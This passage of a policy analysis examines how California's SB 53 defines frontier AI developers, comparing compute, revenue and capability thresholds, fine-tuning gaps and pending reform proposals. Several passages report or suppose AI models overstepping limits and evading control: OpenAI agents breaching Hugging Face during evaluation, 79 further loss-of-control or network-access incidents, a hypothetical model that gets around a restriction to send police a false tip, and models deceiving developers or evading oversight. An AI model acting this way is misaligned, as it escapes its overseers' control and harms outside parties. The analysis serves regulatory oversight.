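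Companies know their full-year revenue only after the year ends, so a test based on current sales would leave them unsure when their duties began. But a nine-month lag is long for this industry. Private companies also often don't publish their revenue, so outsiders may be unable to tell when a developer has crossed the threshold.

Inflation is a smaller problem. SB 53 fixes its revenue threshold at $500 million, while SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year, as the text in AGORA shows. If prices rose by 3% a year, $500 million would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the heavier duties would gradually reach somewhat smaller companies. The compute threshold may go out of date much faster, because the operations needed for a given capability may fall by more than 80% in a year. Inflation would also make the law cover too many developers rather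 than too few.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Compute still has practical advantages that are hard to match, and Ansari's paper on hardware lists three: large training runs need buildings and electricity that others can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. A dangerous capability, by contrast, may become apparent only after experts spend weeks testing a finished model.

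A developer can also estimate its compute before training starts, so SB 53 can cover a company while its model is still in training, when there is no finished model to test. Almost all other developers can see that they are below the compute threshold without paying to test whether their models could help build a weapon. A university laboratory that trains a model with 10^22 operations, for example, is far below it.

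The expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 supported this limited use. Its report described compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. The group thought risk evaluations and assessments of a model's effects were also important, and that compute alone was not the best approach.

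Kaplan's disclosure weakens this case but does not defeat it, because compute still matters a great deal to AI research and the strongest models may well remain above 10^26 operations. Nesov made a similar point with a hypothetical calculation. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. On those figures, the threshold would only just apply to a model of that strength, and one more efficiency gain would put the next such model below it.

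The right level for a first filter depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A small developer included by mistake has to write a short report and watch for incidents, but if a dangerous model is left out, the public may get no risk assessment and the state may get no incident report. This is a reason to set the number low and let later tests exclude harmless models. European researchers have raised the opposite concern about the EU's lower threshold. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it periodically.

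The larger problem is that SB 53 uses compute as the final test of whether a model is covered. A compute threshold works as a first filter only if someone can review the models it misses. The European Commission can do this, but no California agency can.

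## The criteria for a new definition and the main candidates

No replacement for SB 53's definitions would do well on every criterion the Department of Technology must weigh. Training compute is the easiest test to apply before a model exists. Capability tests are a better guide to a model's dangers, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Combining the two would probably work better than using either alone, but it would make the law more complicated.

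### What the Department must weigh

Section 22757.14, as Public.Law reproduces it, lists five criteria for the Department's recommendations:

1. *Comparable thresholds.* The Department must consider similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance.
2. *Stakeholder input.* It must take account of the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
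3. *Early determination.* If possible, people should be able to tell before they train or deploy a model whether they will count as a frontier developer or a large one.
4. *Simplicity.* If possible, it should be easy to work out whether the act covers a person or model.
5. *External verifiability.* Parties other than the developer should be able to check the answer.

The act does not rank these criteria or provide a way to resolve conflicts between them. The words "if possible" qualify early determination and simplicity but not verifiability, which is a small reason to give verifiability more weight. Other states' thresholds are not among the criteria, so the Department doesn't have to consider whether a change would make California's thresholds differ from those of New York and Illinois.

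The last three criteria closely follow *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. It discusses them as practical considerations, under the names determination time, measurability and external verifiability. But the report starts from a different principle, that a threshold should match the purpose of the law. For example, a law meant to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few employees, while a law against the misuse of dangerous capabilities could use test results.

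SB 53's list of criteria doesn't include how well a definition picks out the models that could cause a catastrophe. The Department can still consider this, because it must assess developments relevant to the act's purposes and keep the definitions in line with the scientific literature. But if it considered only the listed criteria, it would tend to favor whichever definition is easiest to administer.

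### The duty to align with federal definitions

The Department has less freedom on comparable thresholds than on the other criteria. It must bring its recommendations into line with any definition "adopted in a federal law or regulation", as far as that definition fits the act's purposes. It must also consider international standards and federal guidance, but can reject them.

Guidance counts for more under the designation clause. If a federal agency published a voluntary guide that defined frontier models and set rules for reporting incidents, Cal OES could designate the guide for incident reporting, but the Department would not have to recommend the guide's definition.

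The word "adopted" also excludes bills that have not passed. In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks criticized a draft federal bill for treating models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He said Anthropic had written the bill and, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), thought it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. If Congress passed such a bill, the Department would have to recommend cutting California's threshold to a tenth of its current level, unless it found this conflicted with SB 53's purposes.

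The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) are the best guide to those purposes. The Legislature wanted to address potential catastrophic risk from frontier AI and to create more transparency. It also said that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A lower threshold fits the transparency goal fairly easily, although it could burden developers whose models pose little risk.

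#### A federal threshold of 10^27 operations

A higher federal threshold would be harder to reconcile with the act. Suppose Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^27 operations, and the Department considers that definition in its report for 1 January 2028. A company whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 operations would have no duties under that definition, so it would not have to publish a framework or report an incident.

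Whether the Department should recommend the change depends on how much compute the leading developers are using by then. If the strongest models used 5 × 10^27 operations, the federal definition would still cover them and would release developers that had fallen behind, which would suit the section's aim of covering models at the frontier. But if many of the strongest models were still close to 10^26, or below it, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests, SB 53 would cover almost nobody and produce almost no transparency. The Department could then reasonably refuse to recommend the change.

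The Department could also recommend aligning with the federal definition only in part. The duty to align applies only "to the extent" that the federal definition is consistent with the act's purposes, so the Department could recommend adopting the federal rules for counting operations while keeping the 10^26 figure. Developers would then do one calculation and compare the result with the federal and state thresholds.

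#### A definition that covers only models the government selects

A federal law could instead define a frontier model as any model the Commerce Department selects for review. This would be close to current practice. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing model releases on "unspecified criteria". Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the federal process were still confidential.

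Under such a definition, a developer could not know before training whether its model would count. Outsiders could not check either if the government kept its selections secret. These faults alone would not release the Department from the duty to align, because the act's purposes are the only stated limit on that duty.

SB 53's purposes would probably release the Department of Technology from aligning with a federal definition that covered only models secretly selected by federal officials. Officials might select models for their military value or select none, and SB 53 would then produce little information about catastrophic risk. Secret selections would also be unworkable in a transparency law, since a developer that published the required report would reveal that the government had chosen its model.

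The Department could still use the federal list by recommending that SB 53 cover every model the federal government publicly selects, as well as every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could then come under the act without a new statute. But California would be adopting future federal decisions in advance, which raises the same constitutional doubt as a designation that follows later federal amendments.

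### How the main candidates compare

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four types, based on the developer (such as its revenue or number of employees), the cost of the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as its test results) and its impact (such as its number of users). SB 53 combines a cost threshold with a developer threshold.

The table compares the main alternatives. It leaves out stakeholder input, which is a step in the Department's review and not a property of a definition, and adds a column on catastrophic risk.

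| Candidate | Similar thresholds elsewhere | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute figure, such as 10^25 | EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Only with data from computing facilities | Roughly, and less well as training methods improve |
| Indexed compute figure | None in the laws discussed here | Yes, if the state fixes the figure in advance | Fairly | Only with data from computing facilities | Better than a fixed figure, if the index is accurate |
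| Capability test | EU AI Act, as one factor in designating a model | No | No | Yes, if they can use the model | Best |
| Spending on AI research | A proposed California ballot initiative | Mostly, from the developer's budget | Fairly | Partly | Indirectly |
| Number of users | EU AI Act, as one factor in designating a model | No | Yes, except for open models | Partly | Poorly |
| List of named developers | None in the laws discussed here | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only while the list is up to date |
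| Compute or spending first, then a capability test | EU AI Act, in part | Yes for the first stage | No | Partly | Well |

Stakeholders disagree about how the definition should change. OpenAI urged Congress in September to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom's 2024 veto was partly an objection to strict standards that were based on a model's size and did not adequately consider whether it was used in a high-risk setting. The Reason Foundation considers the thresholds clear and narrow for now but thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better.

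#### Changing the compute figure

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would be the simplest change. It would match the EU's figure and cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. It would also cover more companies that are well behind the leaders, and their number would grow. Bommasani and colleagues add that models for different kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, so a figure that suits language models may not suit models that generate video.

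An indexed figure would change every year by a formula written into the act, without a new bill. The Legislature would first have to decide what the index should follow. The figure would have to fall with gains in algorithmic efficiency to keep covering models of the same capability, or rise with the largest training runs to keep covering only the leading models.

For example, California could set the threshold at one-tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26. The definition would then no longer cover developers that had fallen behind. However, companies often keep the size of their runs secret, and a developer could not plan around a threshold that moved whenever a competitor announced a larger model. The state could solve the planning problem by fixing the figure each January for the following year.

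#### Research spending, users and named lists

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. A test based on research spending would put this into practice. With a threshold of $1 billion a year, it would cover a heavily funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which SB 53's revenue test misses. A ballot initiative reviewed by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) took a similar approach, proposing a state commission to regulate companies that did substantial AI research and development in California and met certain scale thresholds.

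Bommasani and colleagues are wary of general measures of a company's size. They point out that small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, and that large companies in other industries may only be experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on AI research would solve most of the problem with large companies, since a supermarket chain's other spending would not matter, but it would still miss a small company that built a powerful model cheaply.

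Replacing only the revenue test would also leave models trained with less than 10^26 operations uncovered. A company could spend $10 billion on research and still not have to publish a transparency report for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. To cover such models, the Legislature would have to change the definition of frontier model too, for instance by including the most capable models of any developer above the spending threshold.

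User numbers are a poor measure of the risks that SB 53 addresses. A test based on customers would have missed the OpenAI models whose agents broke into Hugging Face, because those models were in an internal evaluation, but it would cover a harmless translation model with 50 million users. User numbers make more sense in a law about the broad social effects of AI, where harm grows with use. Even there, the developer of an open model may not know how many people run it.

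A list of named developers would be clear, and companies would know before training a model whether the act covered them. But a developer founded after the list became law would have no duties under the act until the Legislature added it, which is a serious fault in a clause meant to keep the act current.

### Why capability tests come too late

A capability test fits the purpose of SB 53 better than any other candidate because it measures what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it. But the test results come only after the model has been trained. Suppose the act covered any model that enabled beginners to carry out dangerous laboratory work twice as often as they could with a search engine. If a developer started training in March, finished in September and got test results in October, neither the developer nor the state would know for seven months whether the act applied.

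If the model deceived the developer in June, the developer could not tell whether it had to report the deception within 15 days. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that it is hard to impose duties on a stage of development that ends before anyone knows whether the law applies.

Whether a definition applies during training matters more after the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The present definitions could support such a duty because they already apply during training, but a capability test on its own could not.

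Capability tests are easier to verify than compute figures, at least for models that outsiders can use. Independent researchers can repeat a test, whereas checking a compute figure may require access to records of the developer's hardware. Brookings wrote that no current model met SB 53's threshold, which it put several orders of magnitude above current training runs, yet it counted about five to eight companies as covered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that a few models had already passed the threshold. If two research institutions can disagree this much about how much compute models have used, the public has little chance of checking it.

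Letting each company decide for itself whether a law covers it is risky. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that such a law may have little effect.

Capability tests have a similar weakness if developers run them. A company that wants to stay outside the act has a reason to test lightly or choose an easy test, and experts do not agree on which tests are reliable. California is starting to build a system of outside checks. In September, Newsom signed a law on organizations that independently verify AI systems and another on a state register of AI auditors. The register is not due until 1 January 2029, Xinhua reported, but Newsom has ordered agencies to work faster on both laws.

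The state's November recommendations go further and would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. If the Legislature adopted them, a definition could rely on those tests, and the state might learn of a dangerous capability before training ended.

### Combining compute with a capability test

A two-stage definition could use compute as a first filter, the role that Bommasani and colleagues recommended for it. In the first stage, the act would cover anyone who planned to train a model with more than 10^25 operations or who spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to report incidents and test their models. In the second stage, a developer would take on the act's full duties if its model showed a dangerous capability.

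| Developer | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory training a model with 10^22 operations | Not covered | No tests required |
| A start-up training a weak model with 2 × 10^25 operations | Covered | No further duties if the tests find nothing dangerous |
| A company training a model with 8 × 10^25 operations that could help someone make a pathogen | Covered | Full duties |

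The company in the last row has no duties under SB 53 today if this is its largest model. If a new definition covered the start-up, its main expense would be testing, which could be substantial. The state would have to choose the tests, keep them up to date and decide what score counts as dangerous.

This would also require the Legislature to write new duties along with the new thresholds. SB 53 does not give developers a separate duty to test models to find out whether the act covers them, and the section's aim for large frontier developers is to identify companies with ample resources, not dangerous models.

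In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also warn that governments can act too early and entrench ineffective policies. This risk is a reason to keep particular tests out of the statute, since only another bill could replace them there.

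### Fine-tuning another company's open-weight model

Any definition based on compute must specify whose operations count when one company builds on another's work. This question comes up most often with *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. Curl suggests that Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned one of them for customer service.

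Suppose a laboratory releases an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a travel company with $12 billion in revenue uses another 10^22 operations to fine-tune it. Under the definitions on Counsel Stack, the travel company's version is a frontier model, because the two amounts add up to 2.0001 × 10^26 operations.

The travel company is probably not a frontier developer. To be one, it would also have to meet the threshold with its own computing power, and it used only one ten-thousandth of that amount. The original training compute counts toward the model's total, but probably not toward the company's.

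The Attorney General could argue that the company "used" the laboratory's compute by building on its model, because the developer definition refers to a calculation that includes the original run. But on that reading, anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the extra condition, making it redundant, and courts usually try to avoid such readings.

| Compute used for the original model | Compute used by the second company | Is the result a frontier model? | Is the second company a frontier developer? |
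|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | Yes | Probably not |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Not disclosed | 10^22 | Unknown | Probably not |

The narrower reading counts only a company's own operations toward its status, which makes the act much easier to apply. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could work out the total. Under the narrower reading, Airbnb doesn't need Alibaba's figure.

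The drawback is that nobody may have to report on the modified model. *More on SB 53* discusses whether the original developer must update its transparency report when an unrelated company, perhaps an anonymous one, substantially changes an open-weight model. The original developer probably does not have to, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a model, and it did not deploy the changed version. If the second company removed the safeguards against helping with weapons, neither company would have to publish an assessment of the result. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier products in this way with little oversight.

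SB 1047 addressed fine-tuning explicitly. In the version the California State Assembly analyzed, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model created a new covered model. In a draft quoted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a modified model no longer counted as a derivative if fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that threshold would be 5 × 10^25.

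The fixed figure is easier to use, since a company can count its own operations. Secrecy is still a problem, because the company must find out whether the original model was covered. It is a bigger problem under the proportional rule, which requires knowing the exact amount of compute used for the original.

Curl proposes counting all the compute that went into a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This definition would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl assigns the change to the Department, although only the Legislature could make it. The proposal fits the section's aim of covering developers who are themselves at the frontier, but a company such as Airbnb could grow its AI business for years before anyone agreed it was substantial.

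*Distillation*, training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", creates another gap. A company could train a teacher with 5 × 10^26 operations, use it only in-house and sell a student trained with 3 × 10^25. SB 53 would probably not require a transparency report for either model, because the company has not deployed the teacher and the student is below the threshold. If the company had enough revenue to count as large, the state would receive confidential summaries of any assessment of the teacher's in-house risks, but the company would not have to tell the public about the student's risks.

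Curl suggests that the Department may need to include the teacher's compute, which would bring the student's total to 5.3 × 10^26. This works if one company trains both models, but it is much harder if the teacher is a competitor's model whose compute the company does not know. A capability test would avoid this accounting because it would measure the student directly.

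## Which assessment duties the clauses keep current and which they leave fixed

Neither of SB 53's updating clauses changes what a developer must examine when it assesses catastrophic risk. The yearly definition review can lead the Legislature to change which companies must do assessments and for which models. The federal designation clause replaces only incident reporting. The content of an assessment depends mostly on the developer's own framework, which the developer can rewrite at any time.

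The table shows how both clauses apply to each of the main duties in the enacted text that AGORA reproduces. Only the Legislature can make the changes in the fourth column.

| Duty | Who has it | Can a designated federal rule replace it? | What could a new definition change? | Who can change its content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | No | Who needs one, and for which models | The developer, within the ten required matters |
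| Review the framework at least once a year | Large frontier developers | No | Who must do it | The Legislature |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | No | Who must do it, and for which models | The Legislature |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers | No | Who must do it, and for which models | The developer, by changing the assessments in its framework |
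| Send Cal OES summaries of in-house risk assessments | Large frontier developers | No | Who must do it, and for which models | The developer, which can also set another reasonable schedule |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No | Who must comply, and for which models | The Legislature |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Yes, if the developer opts in | Who must report, and for which models | The Legislature, or Cal OES by designating a federal rule |
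| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | No | Who must comply | The Legislature |

### How the framework determines what developers assess

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it does not list tests that the developer must run. The transparency report must summarize the assessments "conducted pursuant to" that framework. If a framework provides for tests on biological weapons but none on extortion by autonomous agents, the developer has no extortion test to summarize.

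The Attorney General could argue that such a framework is not a "compliant document", because extortion is part of the act's definition of catastrophic risk. But the act does not say how many tests are enough or how demanding they must be. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no standard for these disclosures, and a developer only has to explain what it does about catastrophic risk, if anything. The duty to send Cal OES summaries is similarly weak. It covers "any assessment" of risk from in-house use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send.

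The framework must also describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This is the act's only link between the content of assessments and outside developments, and the act does not require the developer to adopt any particular standard.

Suppose NIST publishes a guide in March 2027 on testing whether models can help someone make a pathogen. The guide contains no rules on reporting incidents and does not define a frontier model, so neither updating clause applies to it. A large developer that last reviewed its framework on 10 January 2027 has until 10 January 2028 to review it again. If the developer adopts the guide on 5 January 2028 and the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification by 4 February. From then on, skipping the tests would violate SB 53. If the developer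 decides against the guide, it can leave its tests unchanged.

A developer could also promise to follow the guide as NIST amends it. That would avoid the constitutional doubt about Cal OES designating future versions of a federal rule, because the developer would be making a promise about its own conduct and the Legislature would not be delegating power.

The yearly review can make a framework weaker as well as stronger. For instance, a developer might raise the test score at which it treats a model as dangerous. It would have to publish the change and a justification, and the act's ban on misleading statements would cover both, but no state agency could reject the new score.

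The act's penalty provision does not mention a developer that skips its yearly review. The Attorney General would probably have to rely on the developer's framework, which must describe how the developer revisits and updates it. If the developer promised a review every January and skipped one, it would have failed to comply with its own framework.

### What neither clause reaches

Four parts of SB 53 stay the same until the Legislature amends them:

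- *Catastrophic risk.* The figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage are fixed, as are the three kinds of model behavior that count.
- *Critical safety incidents.* The Department's yearly review does not cover the four categories.
- *Deadlines.* These apply to incident reports, emergency alerts and changes to frameworks.
- *Penalties.* Neither clause can raise the $1 million maximum or extend it to smaller developers.

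A designated federal rule could have a shorter deadline or cover more kinds of incident, but only developers that opted in would have to follow it under SB 53. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident both refer to frontier models, so lowering the compute threshold in the definition of frontier model would apply both definitions to more models without adding any kind of harm. If a model acting alone carried out a cyberattack that did $600 million in damage and injured nobody, the attack would probably not count as a critical safety incident at any compute threshold.

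The whistleblower provisions are in California's Labor Code and have their own definition of catastrophic risk, which covers all foundation models. An employee who manages the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer can therefore warn the Attorney General about a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, if the employee reasonably believes it creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. The developer would not have to report an incident involving that model, although the act encourages it to. If the Legislature changed the definition of catastrophic risk for developers, it would have to amend the Labor Code separately to make the same change for whistleblowers.

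### Unintended actions on real websites

Suppose a developer gives a model live internet access during an evaluation. The model works around a restriction and sends a police website a false tip about an unsolved murder, but nobody gets hurt.

The tip would fall well outside the act's four kinds of incident. It doesn't fit the categories on stolen weights and loss of control because no one was killed or injured, or the category on catastrophic harm because it does no harm on that scale. The remaining category requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This model gave false information to the police, not its developer, and one false tip would hardly show such an increase.

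The developer might take two months to notice the tip. SB 53 would not prevent that delay even if the event qualified, because its 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. Lowering the compute threshold might bring more models under the act, but the tip would still not fit any of the four categories.

The developer could still make a safeguard legally binding by committing to it in its framework. If it committed to running evaluations without live internet access, it would violate SB 53 by breaking that commitment, and it would have to publish a justification for dropping the commitment if the change was material. Other developers could keep giving their models live access.

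The same gap affects incidents at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it had lost control of models or models had gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Cal OES concluded that the breach did not require a report, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report most of the others unless they caused injuries or involved deception of OpenAI. Cal OES's first annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, could omit them all.

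The Attorney General has other ways to act. Focal News reports that Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had failed to adequately secure and monitor its model testing. A lawsuit can reveal facts, but only after an incident, and it does not give the state regular information about similar incidents.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In an announcement on 18 November, the Governor of California cited growing concern about AI companies using AI to build new models. Suppose this practice makes one developer's models improve twice as fast.

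Faster research is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless it leads to one of the three listed kinds of model behavior. The framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively in-house and the risk that the model will get around oversight during that use. A developer would therefore have to consider whether a model that writes training code might evade the developer's control, but would not have to tell the state that the model had doubled the pace of its research.

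A developer might set its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, beyond which it would take extra precautions. The threshold would have legal force under SB 53 only if the developer included it in the framework it publishes under the act. If it appeared only in a separate voluntary policy, the developer could change it without giving the notice and justification that the act requires for framework changes. A competitor without such a threshold would not have to adopt one.

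Faster progress also makes a yearly review less useful. If models improve twice as fast, developers make what used to be two years of progress between reviews. Ziosi and colleagues list *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human input, among the challenges California still has to address.

### The executive order and the November report

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September did not amend SB 53. It told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November, after consulting Cal OES and national experts. The State of California's text of the order asked the agency to assess whether at least four changes were feasible and likely to work:

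1. Large frontier developers would have outside verifiers based in their laboratories to carry out periodic audits.
2. Outside verifiers would check developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
3. Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and a verifier would keep checking that it worked.
4. The definition of critical safety incident would include a range of loss-of-control incidents, among them those that large developers had recently reported.

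The proposed incident definition would fill a gap in the Department's yearly review. But it would be a single update based on incidents the state already knows about. If models later caused a new kind of incident, the Legislature would have to amend the definition again.

Under the order's proposal, an independent verification organization would decide which standards were adequate for checking a developer's documents. This would create a new way to keep assessments current, because the organization could adopt a better test without waiting for a new statute. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that the two audit laws Newsom signed in September do not require any laboratory to be audited. The order brought forward work on both laws, with deadlines of 1 May and 1 December 2027, but only the Legislature can make audits compulsory.

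*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including the kill switch.

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went further than the order asked. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The state would then decide what counts as adequate safety work, a decision SB 53 leaves to developers.

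The summary's list of proposals does not name an agency to set the standards or the cap, or give a schedule for revising them. If the Legislature wrote the standards into statute, they could go out of date, as SB 53's compute threshold has. Letting an agency set them would restore and extend the kind of rulemaking power that the Legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates supported the proposals.

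### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

The most specific proposal comes from Attorney General Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker. Becker announced it on 4 December in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* and introduced the bill on 7 December, the first day of the legislative session. The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research* called it the main bill in the Legislature for slowing AI development on safety grounds.

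According to Focal News, the bill would place three main duties on leading developers:

- They would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.
- They could devote only a limited share of their computing power to recursive self-improvement.
- They would have to wait before using a new model in-house to train other models.

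Cal OES would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. This would be a much larger role than it has under SB 53, where its only express power to make regulations is for designating federal rules. The agency has some expertise to draw on, as Ziosi and colleagues note that Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

The table compares these proposals with the ways of updating SB 53 today.

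| Law or proposal | What could change | Who would change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's framework review | The content of risk assessments | Each large developer | Review at least once a year |
| SB 53's definition review | Which developers and models the act covers | The Legislature | Recommendations once a year |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Standards for checking developers' documents, if the Legislature requires checks | Independent verification organizations | No interval set |
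| November report | Baseline safety standards and a cap on self-improvement | The state | No interval announced |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | The compute cap and the waiting period | Cal OES | Every quarter |

KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that a lawmaker introduced a package on 7 December with safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The package is probably separate from Becker's bill, which would cap self-improvement rather than ban it.

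### Objections to the proposals

A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement does not limit the total used. Under a 10% cap, a company with 100,000 chips can use 10,000 of them for self-improvement. If it later has 400,000 chips, it can use 40,000. Cal OES would have to cut the cap to 2.5% to keep the number at 10,000, and even that would not account for faster chips or better algorithms. This is a good reason to adjust the cap often.

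However, California's ordinary rulemaking is too slow for quarterly changes. It takes about six months, by which time Cal OES would be due to make two more adjustments. The bill would need a faster procedure, which would leave companies and the public less time to comment. Developers would also find it harder to plan a long training run if the limits could change halfway through.

Deciding which computing counts may also be difficult. A model that designs its successor is clearly doing the kind of work the bill addresses, but it is less clear whether the cap should cover an engineer's use of a model to fix a bug in training software. A broad definition could restrict routine programming, while a narrow one would let companies avoid the cap by renaming the work. The independent evaluators would have to enforce the definition every month, and Becker said the cost of their work was still unsettled.

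The bill's coverage raises a similar problem. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. If the bill ranked developers by their progress, a company might not know whether it was fifth or sixth without confidential information about its rivals. The Department of Technology's criteria for SB 53 favor definitions that a developer can apply before training, which would be hard to do with such a ranking.

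Moses writes that AI laboratories tend to oppose any government power to shut down their models, although they might support well-written safety requirements. The trade groups that fought the Attorney General's rulemaking power in 2025 could also object that Cal OES would have more discretion over companies' research than the Attorney General would have had over a definition.

Some people who worry about AI risk think safety standards would do too little. In a comment on Moses's post, Raemon argued that California needs to slow training and that safety requirements would probably cause only minor delays. Becker's cap addresses that concern more directly than the November report's baseline standards do.

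The warning from Ziosi and colleagues about entrenching ineffective policies also applies to the bill. Cal OES could correct a wrong starting percentage through quarterly adjustments, but it apparently could not replace the share of computing power as the measure, even if that share is a poor measure of the danger.

Even a well-designed cap could take effect late. If Becker's bill passes as an ordinary bill in 2027, it will take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 13 months after its introduction. Moses favors an urgency clause for new shutdown powers to avoid such a delay.

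## How federal preemption would affect the clauses

No federal law preempts SB 53 as of December 2026. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace most of SB 53's duties with federal ones that are generally stricter, leaving the designation clause with no purpose. The definition review would survive because it binds a state agency, but the Legislature could do little with the review's recommendations.

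### What SB 53 provides about federal law

Under Section 5 of SB 53, the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without these words, but they suggest that the Legislature expected federal law to displace parts of the act rather than all of it.

The severability provision likewise keeps the rest of the act in force if a court holds one provision, or one application of it, invalid, as long as the rest can work without the invalid part. If federal law displaced only incident reporting, large developers would still need frameworks. If it displaced only the framework duty, the transparency report would shrink, because its risk summaries cover assessments made under the framework, but developers would still have to publish the basic facts about each model.

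SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. Suppose the Defense Department hires a developer to adapt a frontier model, and the contract forbids the developer from telling anyone else about the model's failures. If the model then deceives the developer in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, reporting it to Cal OES would breach the contract, so SB 53 does not require a report. If the contract only requires the developer to tell the Defense Department first, the developer can comply with both the contract and SB 53, so it must still report to Cal OES.

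A federal agency and a company can create this exemption by agreeing on terms, without an act of Congress, and SB 53 does not require them to tell the state. A developer that wanted to keep incidents from California could therefore ask for a broad confidentiality clause. The word "strictly" limits the exemption to terms the developer cannot obey while also obeying SB 53.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

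In May 2025, before SB 53 was enacted, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, as part of a large budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from its version of the bill, and the ban never became law.

President Trump then tried executive action, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the US Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In the same order, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC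 does not appear to have adopted one.

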